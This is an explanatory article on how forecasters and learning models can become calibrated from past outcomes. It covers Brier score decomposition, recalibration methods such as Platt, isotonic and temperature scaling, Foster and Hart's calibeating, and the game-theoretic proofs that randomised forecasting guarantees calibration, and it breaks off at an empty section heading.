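# Can an agent become calibrated within a single domain by learning from past outcomes?

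## What does it mean to have no predictable bias in one domain?

A forecaster is calibrated when events she gives a certain probability happen about that often. If she announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. The idea developed in meteorology. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) begins its account of weather forecasting in 1906, when W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, wanted a number attached to every prediction. Psychologists, medical statisticians and computer scientists have since applied the same test to people, risk models and learning algorithms.

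A forecaster has a predictable bias when someone watching her can tell, before the outcome, whether her estimate is too high or too low. Having no predictable bias is a stronger property than calibration, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be predictably biased.

A forecaster has both properties within a domain, meaning a class of questions that one can recognise before their answers are known, such as whether it will rain the next day at a given station. If she could draw the boundary afterwards, she would include only the days she got right. The evidence within a domain comes from resolved questions, those whose outcomes are known. In an example from Lichtenstein and colleagues, someone gives a probability today that it will rain tomorrow, and tomorrow she reads the rain gauge.

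One outcome gives little evidence of whether a forecaster is biased. If she gave a 70% chance of rain and the day stayed dry, she may still have been right to say 70%. Lichtenstein and colleagues contrast this with a judge who gives a probability of 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions, of which only 25 turn out to be true. They start from the view that a probability is a degree of belief, with no correct value in the world to compare it with, so we can detect a fault only by pooling many outcomes. Someone who gives 80% to each of many statements is overconfident if 70% of them are true and underconfident if 95% are.

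We can calculate how much variation the "about" in the definition allows. If the chance of rain is 70% on each of a hundred independent days, the number of wet days has a standard deviation of 4.6, so even a flawless forecaster will often see 65 or 75. For a precise calibration curve in medicine, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without it.

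### Scoring the forecasts

Take N resolved questions. Write pᵢ for the probability the forecaster gave to question i, and yᵢ for the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Now put all the questions that received the same probability v into one group, with n(v) for the size of the group and ȳ(v) for the share of its events that happened. The calibration error is the average gap between the two, with each group counting in proportion to its size:

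Calibration error = Σ (n(v)/N) · |v − ȳ(v)|

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, square the gaps instead and call the result the calibration score:

K = Σ (n(v)/N) · (v − ȳ(v))²

For yes-or-no questions, K lies between the square of the calibration error and the calibration error, so if either K or the calibration error shrinks to zero, the other does too.

Neither number registers how well the forecaster tells wet days from dry ones. That is refinement, and its score is the variance left inside the groups:

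R = Σ (n(v)/N) · ȳ(v) · (1 − ȳ(v))

R is zero when every group is pure, all rain or all dry, and lower is better.

The usual overall score is older than either. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that the checking of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, in large part because nobody could agree on a scale of goodness. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

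B = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

It splits exactly into the other two. Within the group that received probability v, write each error as v − yᵢ = (v − ȳ(v)) + (ȳ(v) − yᵢ) and square it. The squares of the first bracket add up to n(v) · (v − ȳ(v))². The squares of the second add up to n(v) times the variance of the group. The cross term vanishes, because deviations from a group's own average sum to zero. Add up the groups, divide by N, and

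B = K + R

Foster and Hart credit this split to Sanders (1963) and Murphy (1972). Suppose it rained on 40% of the days for which a forecaster said 70%. The calibration part of her Brier score on those days is the squared gap between forecast and frequency, 0.3² = 0.09. The refinement part is the variance of the outcomes, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so her total score is 0.33. If she had said 40% on those days, she would have scored 0.24. Replacing the forecast for a group of days with the group's observed frequency removes the calibration part and leaves the refinement part unchanged, and every method of recalibration relies on this.

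Lichtenstein and colleagues describe how Murphy also divided the score into three parts: the uncertainty in the events, plus the calibration term, minus a term for how far the frequency in each group differs from the overall frequency. They warn that Murphy designed this division for repeated forecasts of the same kind of event, such as rain, and that the uncertainty term means nothing for a mix of examination questions. The division therefore depends on the forecasts sharing a domain.

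The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule: its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability she believes. If she believes q and reports p, she expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest at p = q. Plain absolute error lacks this property. Someone who believes 70% expects an absolute error of 0.42 if she says so and only 0.30 if she says 100%.

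Foster and Hart illustrate what calibration leaves out with a climate in which it rains on every odd day and never on an even day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days. Another says 50% every day. A third has noticed the pattern but forecasts cautiously, saying 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. Over any even number of days, they score as follows:

| Forecasts (odd days, even days) | Calibration score K | Refinement score R | Brier score B |
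|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50%, 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75%, 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The first two forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, but the one who always says 50% doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The timid forecaster is miscalibrated but has a better Brier score, a quarter of the 50% forecaster's. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration. *Scaffolding Sets* (2021) likewise cautions that a small calibration error in a learned predictor does not imply high accuracy.

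Calibration still matters wherever someone acts on a predicted probability. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on 2 million patients. The models rank patients almost equally well (0.771 and 0.776 on a scale where 1 is perfect ranking), but NICE Framingham overestimates risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for the calibrated model, QRISK2-2011.

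The Brier score is also limited, because it doesn't show whether a forecaster missed a pattern that someone else could have found. If each day has an independent 50% chance of rain, no forecaster can expect a score better than 0.25. A forecaster who says 50% every day also scores 0.25 when rainy and dry days alternate, even though someone who knew the pattern could have predicted every day correctly.

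### Errors an observer can predict

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls an agent epistemically efficient, relative to you and within a domain, if you "cannot predict directional biases in the agent's estimates".

An efficient agent can be wrong, even badly wrong. The entry's example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. Nobody should assume that a superintelligence, an agent far more capable than any human, knows the exact number. But nobody should expect to know in advance that it will guess 10% too high, either. Whatever reasoning led a person to expect the overestimate would be open to the superintelligence as well, and it could take off the 10% itself. (The star is a matter of quantity where rain is a matter of yes or no, but the gap is easy to cross: any quantity can be turned into questions of the form "are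 there more than so many?")

The argument assumes, as Arbital acknowledges, that the agent can learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that humans use. One may grant this for an imagined superintelligence, but a weather forecaster has to demonstrate it for each station.

Whether a forecaster is efficient depends on what the observer knows. The forecaster who says 50% every day in the alternating climate is efficient relative to a visitor who doesn't know the pattern, because the visitor cannot predict which way she will be wrong. But a resident who has been counting the days knows that she will be 50 points too low tomorrow and 50 points too high the day after, so relative to the resident she is inefficient. One reader who commented on the Arbital entry describes being in the visitor's position in a trading game, where the market might well be wrong and a given bet might pay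 off, but he was sure to lose in expectation if he bet at all.

Efficiency is also relative to a domain. The resident may be unable to improve the same forecaster's temperature forecasts. Whether efficiency can be confined to one domain in this way is a separate dispute.

### Four conditions

Between being right on average and being efficient lie two intermediate conditions. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, supply the idea that puts them in order. A forecast is ideal relative to a body of information if it equals the true probability of the event given that information. It is calibrated if it is ideal relative to the information in the forecast itself. Feed in more information and the demand gets stronger. With p for the forecast, y for the outcome and E for the average over the domain, the conditions are:

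1. Right on average: E[y − p] = 0.
2. Calibrated: E[y − p | p = v] = 0 for every probability v in use.
3. Calibrated within every recognisable subgroup: E[y − p | p = v, case in S] = 0 for every v and every subgroup S on a stated list. The technical name is multicalibration.
4. Free of any error the observer can predict: E[y − p | I] = 0, where I is everything the observer knows before the outcome, the forecast included.

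Each condition implies the weaker ones, provided that the list of subgroups includes the whole domain and that the observer can recognise every subgroup on the list. This is because errors that average to zero in every part also average to zero over the whole. The fourth formula slightly idealises the observer by assuming that she draws every conclusion her information supports. Real observers miss some of those conclusions, and an error that nobody has worked out how to predict does not count against efficiency relative to them.

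None of these implications holds in reverse. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, give an example that satisfies only one of the first two conditions. Every case has a true chance of one half, and a predictor assigns 1 to half of the cases and 0 to the rest. Its average prediction is exactly right, but the events happen half the time whether it assigned them 1 or 0.

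In their example, half the members of a population are certain to have the outcome, half are certain not to, and a predictor gives everyone a probability of 1/2. The predictor is calibrated because half the people given that probability have the outcome. But if the two halves can be told apart beforehand, its predictions are predictably too low for one and too high for the other. The forecaster who says 50% every day while the weather alternates has the same bias on odd and even days.

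Suppose a forecaster checks her forecasts on four subgroups: days with a sea wind, days with a land wind, days with a rising barometer and days with a falling one. All four combinations of wind and barometer are equally common, and it rains exactly when a sea wind meets a falling barometer or a land wind meets a rising one. She says 50% every day. Rain falls on half of the days in each subgroup, so she passes all four checks, but an observer who considers wind and barometer together can predict every one of her errors. She could add the combinations to her list and become efficient relative to that observer, though someone with a satellite picture might still find another mistake.

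Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require calibration only on subgroups that could have been identified from the data in advance. Suppose an algorithm gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance, and it rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that her city's sunny days were as sunny as B's, yet were given a much higher chance of rain. But nobody could have picked out those days beforehand, so the error on them is bad luck. They also consider a much broader requirement, calibration on every subgroup that an efficient computation could pick out from the data. An observer with the same data could find very little bias left in the forecasts of an algorithm that met it.

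Exact equality is unattainable in practice, so their definitions allow some error. A predictor is calibrated to within α if, after excluding at most a fraction α of the cases, the average true probability among the remaining cases given each value v is within α of v. These definitions compare forecasts with true probabilities, whereas Lichtenstein and colleagues recognised only beliefs and outcomes. The disagreement has little effect on the arithmetic, because in large groups of sufficiently independent cases the observed frequency is close to the average true probability.

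Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four similar levels of calibration in medical statistics, which they call mean, weak, moderate and strong. Mean calibration is being right on average, and moderate calibration is calibration as defined here. Weak calibration falls between them and requires only that risks be neither too high or too low overall, nor too extreme or not extreme enough. Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to match the observed proportion for every possible combination of the predictors, which is subgroup calibration with the longest list the data allow. They call it utopic and advise against aiming for it. Even strong calibration falls short of efficiency relative to a doctor who has noticed something about the patient that is not among the predictors.

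Each condition requires much more from the record of past cases than the one before. To be right on average, an agent needs only the overall frequency. To be calibrated, it needs a frequency for each probability it uses, so 1,000 resolved questions spread evenly over ten probabilities give it 100 cases for each. Splitting each 100 by five yes-or-no features, which make 32 combinations, leaves about three cases per combination. Efficiency may depend on something the observer knows that isn't in the record.

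## How does a forecaster correct its estimates against past outcomes?

A forecaster with a record of resolved questions can look up how often events happened when she gave them an 80% chance, and report that frequency the next time she would have said 80%. All recalibration methods build on this idea, and they differ mainly in how much they assume about the shape of her errors. The more a method assumes, the fewer past cases it needs, but the worse it does when its assumptions are wrong.

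### Fitting one correction to a finished record

Suppose a forecaster gave an 80% chance on each of 200 questions, and 130 of the events happened. The observed frequency is 65%, so she replaces 80% with 65%. Her Brier score on those questions was 0.25, the same as if she had said 50% every time. The correction would have lowered it by 0.15² = 0.0225, to 0.2275.

The 65% is only an estimate, with a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35/200), or about 3.4 points, so she should expect to gain slightly less on new questions. If a forecast of v has a long-run frequency of θ, and she estimates θ from n independent cases, the correction lowers her expected Brier score on new cases by

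(v − θ)² − θ(1 − θ)/n

The second term is the squared standard error, which is only 0.0011 with 200 cases. But suppose she has 20 cases and her 80% events really happen 75% of the time. The first term is then 0.0025 and the second is 0.0094, so on average the correction makes her forecasts worse.

A forecaster who uses many different probabilities has to group them into bins, such as 70% to 80%, and replace the forecasts in each bin with the frequency at which those events happened. This assumes that forecasts in the same bin need the same corrected value. It assumes nothing about how one bin relates to the next, so each bin needs its own sample. When the frequency is near 50%, even 100 cases in a bin leave a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

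Isotonic regression adds the assumption that events with higher forecasts never happen less often than events with lower ones. *Labels in Extremes* (2024) describes it as a least-squares problem. The method divides the forecasts into intervals and gives each interval one corrected value, choosing the values that minimise the squared error without falling from one interval to the next. Suppose a forecaster has 100 cases each at 60%, 70% and 80%, and 52, 66 and 62 of the events happened. The last two frequencies are in the wrong order, so the method pools them. It corrects 60% to 52%, and both 70% and 80% to 64%. If her 80% events are in fact likelier than her 70% events, pooling makes her forecasts less refined.

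Platt scaling replaces the steps with a smooth curve. Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, write it as

q = σ(a·logit(p) + b)

where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) is the logarithm of the odds, and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. In terms of odds, the formula raises the forecaster's odds to the power a and multiplies them by eᵇ. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, it takes the square root of the odds. A forecast of 80% has odds of 4 to 1, which become 2 to 1, or about 67%. For 90%, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, or 75%. For 95%, odds of 19 to 1 become about 4.4 to 1, or 81%.

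An a between 0 and 1 corrects overconfidence by pulling forecasts away from the extremes, and an a above 1 corrects underconfidence. A positive b raises forecasts that are consistently too low. Gupta and Ramdas add that even a negative a can make sense if higher forecasts have come to mean that the event is less likely. One usually chooses a and b to minimise the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, on past cases. This is the same calculation as a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds.

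Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b fixed at zero. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, write it as σ(logit(p)/T), so a temperature T of 2 gives the square root again. It leaves 50% where it is, and therefore cannot help a forecaster who is too high on everything. Beta calibration goes the other way and adds a third parameter:

q = σ(a·log p + b·log(1 − p) + c)

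Setting b = −a gives Platt scaling back. When b is free, a controls the correction to forecasts near 0 and b the correction to forecasts near 1, so the method can suit someone who judges unlikely events well but is overconfident about likely ones. These are the corrected values for one choice of parameters in each method:

| Original forecast | Temperature, T = 2 | Platt, a = 1, b = −0.5 | Beta, a = 1, b = −0.5, c = 0 |
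|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 6% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% | 41% |
| 80% | 67% | 71% | 64% |
| 90% | 75% | 85% | 74% |
| 95% | 81% | 92% | 81% |

These curves have so few parameters that they need far fewer cases than bins do. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) compares Platt scaling with isotonic regression on boosted trees, classifiers that add up many small decision trees and tend to give probabilities too far from 0 and 1. The experiment varied the number of cases used for fitting from 32 to 8,192 and averaged the results over eight problems. Recalibration helped even with very small samples. Below about 2,000 cases, Platt scaling had the lower squared error, because isotonic regression more easily fits the noise in a small sample. Temperature scaling can work with even fewer cases. Afrin and Shihab studied language models that grade answers and state a probability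 that each answer is correct. They fitted a temperature to only 16 graded answers from the relevant subject, and report that this made the probabilities worse in 9% of their tests.

According to *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025), Platt scaling leaves forecasts biased if the true relation does not follow the assumed curve, even with more data. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) gives an example. People who model rare events often discard most of the non-events before training, which makes the model's probabilities far too high. The paper proves that Platt scaling cannot properly calibrate even a perfect model trained this way. The failure is easy to miss because the original forecasts are so bad that the correction still improves them.

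The proof concerns a version of Platt scaling that uses the model's probability as the input to the logistic regression. The version above uses the log-odds, and it can correct the error exactly. If the modeller keeps one non-event in nine, the model's odds are nine times too high, and setting a = 1 and b = −log 9 divides them by nine. Whether Platt scaling works here therefore depends on which input it uses, which descriptions of the method often omit.

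Platt and temperature scaling with a positive slope a keep forecasts in the same order and never merge different forecasts, so they leave refinement unchanged, and any change in the Brier score comes from calibration. But they cannot fix the order when a forecaster's 70% events happen less often than her 60% events. Gupta and Ramdas cite a proof that even the best Platt curve is miscalibrated for some sources of data, and that a method meant to work for every source must use bins in some form.

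### Telling real error from chance

To know whether her estimates need correcting, or whether a correction has worked, a forecaster has to measure her calibration error from a limited number of cases. The usual measurement comes out too high.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still have a measured calibration error above zero, because chance pushes some observed frequencies above her forecasts and others below. The calibration error counts gaps in either direction as positive, so they add up instead of canceling. If she uses ten probabilities (5%, 15% and so on up to 95%) on 20 independent questions each, her expected measured error is about 7 points. It falls to about 3 points with 100 questions per probability and about 1 point with 1,000.

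We can calculate the overstatement exactly for the calibration score K, which squares the gaps. Chance alone adds v(1 − v)/n to the expected squared gap in a group of n cases, an average of 0.0084 over the ten groups. The forecaster can correct for this by subtracting an estimate of this amount, ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(n − 1), from each group's squared gap. For the 200 forecasts of 80%, this lowers the squared gap from 0.0225 to 0.0214.

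The overstatement is worst when no two forecasts are the same. Each group then holds one case, so its observed frequency is 0 or 1, and Foster and Hart note that the refinement score is automatically zero. The entire Brier score then counts as calibration error. People who measure calibration therefore sort nearby forecasts into bins, but bins can hide errors. If events forecast at 71% happen 79% of the time, and equally many events forecast at 79% happen 71% of the time, a bin from 70% to 80% shows no error.

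Because of these problems, Afrin and Shihab treat the Brier score and log loss as their main results and binned calibration error as secondary. Their test sets had only 24 cases, sorted into four bins of equal size, and they draw conclusions from the binned figures only in aggregate.

A forecaster must also test a correction on cases that she did not use to fit it. If she replaces each group's forecast with the group's frequency, her calibration error on those same cases is always zero. Suppose the flawless forecaster does this with her 200 questions. Her Brier score on them falls by 0.0084 on average, but only because the new forecasts fit chance variation in the outcomes. On the next 200 questions, the correction raises her score by 0.0084 on average, because it has replaced ten correct probabilities with noisy estimates.

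The same caution applies to a model that learns from data. It has usually fitted its training cases too closely, so its probabilities look better on those cases than they will on new ones, and a correction fitted to the same cases would be too weak. *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) therefore describes fitting Platt scaling and isotonic regression on an independent set. This splits the data into three parts, one to train the model, one to fit the correction and one to test it. With a few hundred resolved questions in a domain, each part is small, which is a strong reason to prefer a correction method with one or two parameters.

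### Correcting each forecast as it comes

Someone who fits a single correction must first collect a record of past forecasts and outcomes, then rely on the future resembling it. Foster and Hart instead correct every forecast as it arrives. When the forecaster announces a probability, their rule replaces it with the average outcome from the earlier times she announced it. The first time she announces a probability, the rule can replace it with any value.

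They call the result calibeating, because the corrected forecasts beat the forecaster's Brier score by at least her calibration score, apart from an error that shrinks with time. Let B′ be the Brier score of the corrected forecasts after t yes-or-no questions, R the refinement score of the original forecasts, and m the number of different probabilities that she uses. Then

0 ≤ B′ − R ≤ m·(ln t + 1)/t

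The original Brier score is K + R, so once the right-hand side is small, the correction has removed almost all of K. The bound holds for every sequence of forecasts and outcomes, even one that an opponent picked to defeat the rule, so it doesn't require the questions to be independent or the frequency with which her 80% forecasts come true to converge.

The proof is short. Take the questions on which she gave one particular probability, with outcomes y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, and write ȳᵢ for the average of the first i outcomes. When a new outcome arrives at a distance d from the old average, the average moves towards it by d/n, and the sum of squared deviations from the average grows by (1 − 1/n)·d². Adding up these steps gives

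Σ (yᵢ − ȳₙ)² = Σ (1 − 1/i)·(yᵢ − ȳᵢ₋₁)²

The left side is the group's contribution to refinement, which can only be calculated in hindsight because it uses the final average. On the right, yᵢ − ȳᵢ₋₁ is the rule's error on the i-th question, since the rule forecasts the average so far. The rule's total squared error therefore exceeds the hindsight total by the sum of (1/i)·(yᵢ − ȳᵢ₋₁)². Each squared error is at most 1, so the excess is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is at most ln n + 1. Adding up the m groups and dividing by t gives the bound.

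The timid forecaster says 75% on odd days, when it rains, and 25% on even days, when it is dry, so her Brier score is 0.0625. The correction has no history to use on the first two days, so it repeats her forecasts. On day three she says 75%, and the correction changes this to 100% because it rained on the only earlier day when she said 75%. On day four it changes her 25% to 0% for the same reason. The corrected forecasts have no error from day three on, so their total squared error stays at 0.125, and their Brier score is 0.0125 after ten days and 0.00125 after a hundred.

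The guarantee for arbitrary sequences is much weaker than this example suggests. For a forecaster who uses the 11 probabilities from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, the bound is 0.087 after 1,000 questions and 0.011 after 10,000. So after 1,000 questions, an improvement is guaranteed only if the root-mean-square gap between her forecasts and the frequencies is more than 29 points. Foster and Hart reduce the bound to a quarter, and so the 29 points to 15, by including the value 50% in each average with a weight of 1/n on the n-th use of a probability. They also prove that no rule can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than (ln t)/t.

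Gupta and Ramdas tested Foster and Hart's rule on four public sets of real data, including one that records whether bank customers took out a term deposit. Their base model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They passed its probabilities through a Platt curve that they updated after every outcome, then applied the rule in ten bins. If events forecast at 70% to 80% had happened 85% of the time so far, the next forecast in that range became 85%. With the cases in random order, this combination had the lowest calibration error on all four datasets, and the forecasts separated likely from unlikely cases almost as well as before. The results were similar with bins half or twice as wide.

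### Does the correction ever end?

Foster and Hart point out that the corrected forecasts can themselves have a high calibration score. Take the perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 50% every day while wet and dry days alternate, and suppose that the rule also starts with 50% on day one, when it rains. On day two the rule gives 100%, because the only earlier day was wet, and the day is dry. On day three it gives 50%, and it rains. It gives 67% on day four, 60% on day six and 57% on day eight, and all of those days are dry.

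The corrected forecast is therefore 50% on every odd day, when it always rains, and a new number somewhat above 50% on every even day, when it never rains. After 100 days the Brier score is 0.268, compared with 0.25 for the original forecasts. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows a small excess and doesn't require any improvement when there is no calibration error to remove. But the original forecasts were perfectly calibrated, and the whole 0.268 is now calibration error, because each corrected forecast differs by at least 50 percentage points from the frequency of rain on the days it is used.

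One could apply the rule again to the corrected forecasts. It would soon adjust for the fact that rain follows corrected forecasts of 50%. But the new forecasts might need correcting in turn, and so on without end, and Foster and Hart warn that the errors added in each round may soon outweigh the gains.

The regress would stop at a forecast that already agrees with its own record. Whenever the original forecaster says b, the procedure should therefore give a number c that equals the average outcome on the earlier occasions when she said b and the procedure gave c. Such a number may not exist. Suppose the procedure can give only 40% or 50%, and half of the events it put at 40% happened, while 40% of those it put at 50% did. Then each forecast would need correcting to the other.

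Foster and Hart's solution is to randomize the forecast. In this example, the procedure tosses a fair coin to choose between 40% and 50%. Correcting the forecast from the record would change 40% to 50% and 50% to 40%, so the corrected forecast would still be equally likely to be either. The correction therefore doesn't change the expected squared error, whether or not the event happens.

In general, the procedure picks from a grid of d probabilities that comes within δ of every possible forecast. Foster and Hart use the minimax theorem, a basic result about games between two opponents, to show that some random choice always exists for which correction from the record would lower the expected squared error by at most δ². With m again for the number of probabilities that the original forecaster uses, they obtain

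Expected calibration score ≤ δ² + m·d·(ln t + 1)/t

The same expression bounds how far the procedure's expected Brier score can exceed the original forecaster's refinement score. The procedure therefore both removes her calibration error and is itself calibrated, to within about δ, so repeating the correction would remove almost nothing more. Any procedure needs some randomness to be calibrated against every sequence of outcomes.

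The forecaster needs a much longer record, however, because it must now keep an average for every pair of original and corrected forecasts. With 11 values for each and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.126 after 10,000 questions and 0.018 after 100,000. When the outcomes are not chosen adversarially, the simpler rule may do just as well. In Gupta and Ramdas's experiments, the deterministic version, for which they offer no calibration guarantee, did better than the randomised version, which has one.

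*Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reduces part of this loss for yes-or-no questions. It treats each probability the forecaster uses as a separate learning problem, where the goal is to do nearly as well as the best single replacement in hindsight. Foster and Hart's simple rule solves each problem by always using the replacement that has done best so far. The paper combines a learner of this kind with a procedure that keeps its own forecasts calibrated. The excess over the refinement score then shrinks like (log t)/t, the fastest rate possible, while the calibration score shrinks at roughly 1/√t. Foster and Hart's procedure, with the grid tuned to the number of questions, reduces both at roughly t^(−2/3), which is slower for the excess but faster for the calibration score. Whether one method can achieve the better rate for both is an open question.

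The method in *Faster Recalibration of an Online Predictor via Approachability* (2023) guarantees a smaller gain. The corrected forecasts' score is compared with the forecaster's original score, without first subtracting her calibration error. In return, the method controls the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies, a stricter measure than the average squared gap, and works with any scoring rule under which only an honest forecast gets the best expected score.

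### Correcting several forecasters at once

Foster and Hart's rule uses the original forecast only as a label for grouping days, so "a red day" would work as well as "70%". The rule therefore extends easily to several forecasters. It treats their combined announcements as one label and forecasts the average outcome on earlier days with the same combination. Splitting groups more finely cannot raise the average variance within them, so in the long run the combined forecast scores at least as well as every individual forecaster's refinement score.

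A forecaster that combines observers' reports can also do better than any of the observers. In the earlier climate where rain depends on the combination of wind and barometer, one observer might report only the wind and another only the barometer. Neither report is useful alone, but once each of the four combinations has occurred, a rule that uses both predicts every later day correctly.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of forecasters. Three forecasters with 11 probabilities each can produce 1,331 combinations, and after 10,000 questions the bound on the error is still above 1, so it guarantees nothing. Foster and Hart also give a less demanding method, which corrects each forecaster separately and then averages the corrected forecasts, giving more weight to those that have outperformed that average. Its bound in the same example is about 0.03. Chen and colleagues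 also correct each forecaster separately, but combine the results with a standard algorithm for learning which advisers to trust. Their guarantee weakens only with the logarithm of the panel's size, and they prove that no method can guarantee a better rate.

These less demanding methods are guaranteed only to match the best member of the panel after correction. With the wind and barometer observers, correcting each observer's reports separately turns every report into a forecast near 50%, so any weighted average of those forecasts is also near 50%. To learn from the combination of reports, a forecaster needs a record with many cases of each combination.

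## Can calibration be guaranteed whatever the outcomes turn out to be?

Foster and Hart's randomised procedure stays calibrated against every sequence of outcomes, so its user doesn't have to assume anything about the weather. An older, similar-sounding result concerns only what the forecaster herself believes.

### A forecaster's certainty about herself

Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), studied a coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities all come from a single joint distribution over everything she might observe. Each evening she learns what the weather was that day and gives a probability of rain for the next day, conditional on everything she has seen. Dawid proved that she must give probability one to being calibrated in the long run. Someone else may choose the days on which to test her, provided he decides whether to include each day before he sees its weather.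 She must still be certain that the frequency of rain on the chosen days will approach her average forecast for those days.

This follows because a coherent forecast equals the forecaster's expected value of the outcome given all her information. She therefore expects her error to average zero in every circumstance she can recognise. This is the efficiency condition, E[y − p | I] = 0, with the forecaster herself as the observer and E computed from her own probabilities.

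A coherent forecaster's certainty that she will be calibrated does not depend on the actual weather. Suppose she believes that every day has an independent 90% chance of rain, but she works in a desert where it rains on 10% of days. She is certain that 90% of her days will be wet. After 1,000 days, of which 100 were wet, she still says 90%, because she believes past days carry no information about tomorrow. Dawid concludes that any coherent forecaster of this kind must completely discount the possibility of being miscalibrated, however strong the evidence. He calls this a paradox because no realistic forecaster has that much faith in her own record.

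It also makes recalibration look irrational. If she changes her 90% to 10% because of her record, she gives two probabilities to one event on the same information, since she already had the record when she said 90%. A coherent forecaster can learn from her record only if her initial distribution provides for it. She might start by assuming that rain has a fixed but unknown daily chance, with every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible. After r wet days out of n, she then forecasts (r + 1)/(n + 2), which in the desert comes to 101/1,002, or about 10%. Dawid shows that forecasts like these become calibrated if the forecaster's model includes the process that produces the weather. If it doesn't, her forecasts can be coherent and still remain miscalibrated.

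### Weather that depends on the forecast

Dawid doubted, but did not rule out, that some initial distribution would be calibrated for every sequence of weather. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no such distribution exists. In his counterexample, the chance of rain depends on the forecast in such a way that the frequency of rain never matches it. When the forecast is 50% or less, the chance of rain is 50 percentage points higher than the forecast. When the forecast x is above 50%, the chance is 100% − x. It therefore rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on 30% of the days with a forecast of 70%.

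*On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (V'yugin, 2008) attributes to Oakes a simpler rule, under which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. All days with the same forecast then have the same outcome, which is at least 50 percentage points away from the forecast, so the calibration error is never below 0.5. Even a forecaster who knows the rule can't avoid this error, because the weather depends on her forecast.

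A guarantee for every sequence of outcomes has to cover this sequence too, even though nobody thinks that rain behaves like this, so no deterministic method can guarantee calibration. *A Geometric Proof of Calibration* (Mannor and Stoltz, 2010) credits both Oakes and Dawid with showing that a forecaster has to randomise to guarantee calibration.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that randomising is also enough to guarantee calibration. In their setting, the opponent may know the forecaster's method and all her past forecasts, but he must choose today's weather before he sees the result of today's random draw. If she tosses a coin to choose between 49% and 51%, he cannot make it rain exactly when she says 49%. Hart (2023), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that several journals rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and that seven years passed between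 the technical report and publication.

The order of events matters in practice too. If depositors read a forecaster's published probability of a bank run before they decide whether to withdraw their money, the guarantee doesn't apply, because they are responding to the number she actually drew.

### Hart's proof

Hart's 1995 proof treats forecasting as a game over T days between a forecaster, who wants a low calibration error, and a rainmaker, who wants a high one.

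In the easy case, the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy. He may randomise and react to everything that has happened so far, but she can still work out the chance of rain his strategy implies each day. She announces that chance, rounded to the nearest of N evenly spaced values. With N = 10, these are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Rounding moves each forecast by at most 1/(2N), here 5 percentage points, and adds no more than that to her calibration error.

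The rest of her error is chance. Take the n(d) days on which she announces d. The number of wet days among them differs from the sum of their true chances by an amount that averages zero. Each day adds at most 1/4 to its variance, because p(1 − p) is never larger than 1/4, and the errors of different days are uncorrelated. The expected size of the difference is therefore at most ½√n(d). Added up over the N values, this is largest when she uses each of them on T/N days, and then it comes to ½√(NT). Dividing by T gives

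Expected calibration error ≤ 1/(2N) + ½·√(N/T)

After T = N³ days the second term is also 1/(2N), and the total is 1/N.

So for every strategy of the rainmaker, the forecaster has a reply that keeps her expected error to 1/N. But she needs a single method that works against every strategy, which sounds much stronger. Having a reply to each strategy doesn't generally guarantee such a method, because different strategies may need different replies. Von Neumann's minimax theorem does guarantee one, with the same bound on expected error, when each player has finitely many strategies and may choose among them at random. The grid is used to meet the first requirement, since N forecasts, two kinds of weather and T days allow only finitely many strategies.

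Hart points out that both requirements are necessary. If two players each name a whole number and the higher one wins, either player could beat any number she knew in advance, but no number beats all the others. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, neither player has a safe choice without randomising.

With N = 10, the forecaster reaches an expected error of 10 percentage points after 1,000 days, which Hart's tighter calculation reduces to 760 days. Reaching an expected error of 1 point takes a million days, or about 2,700 years.

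### Finding the random forecast

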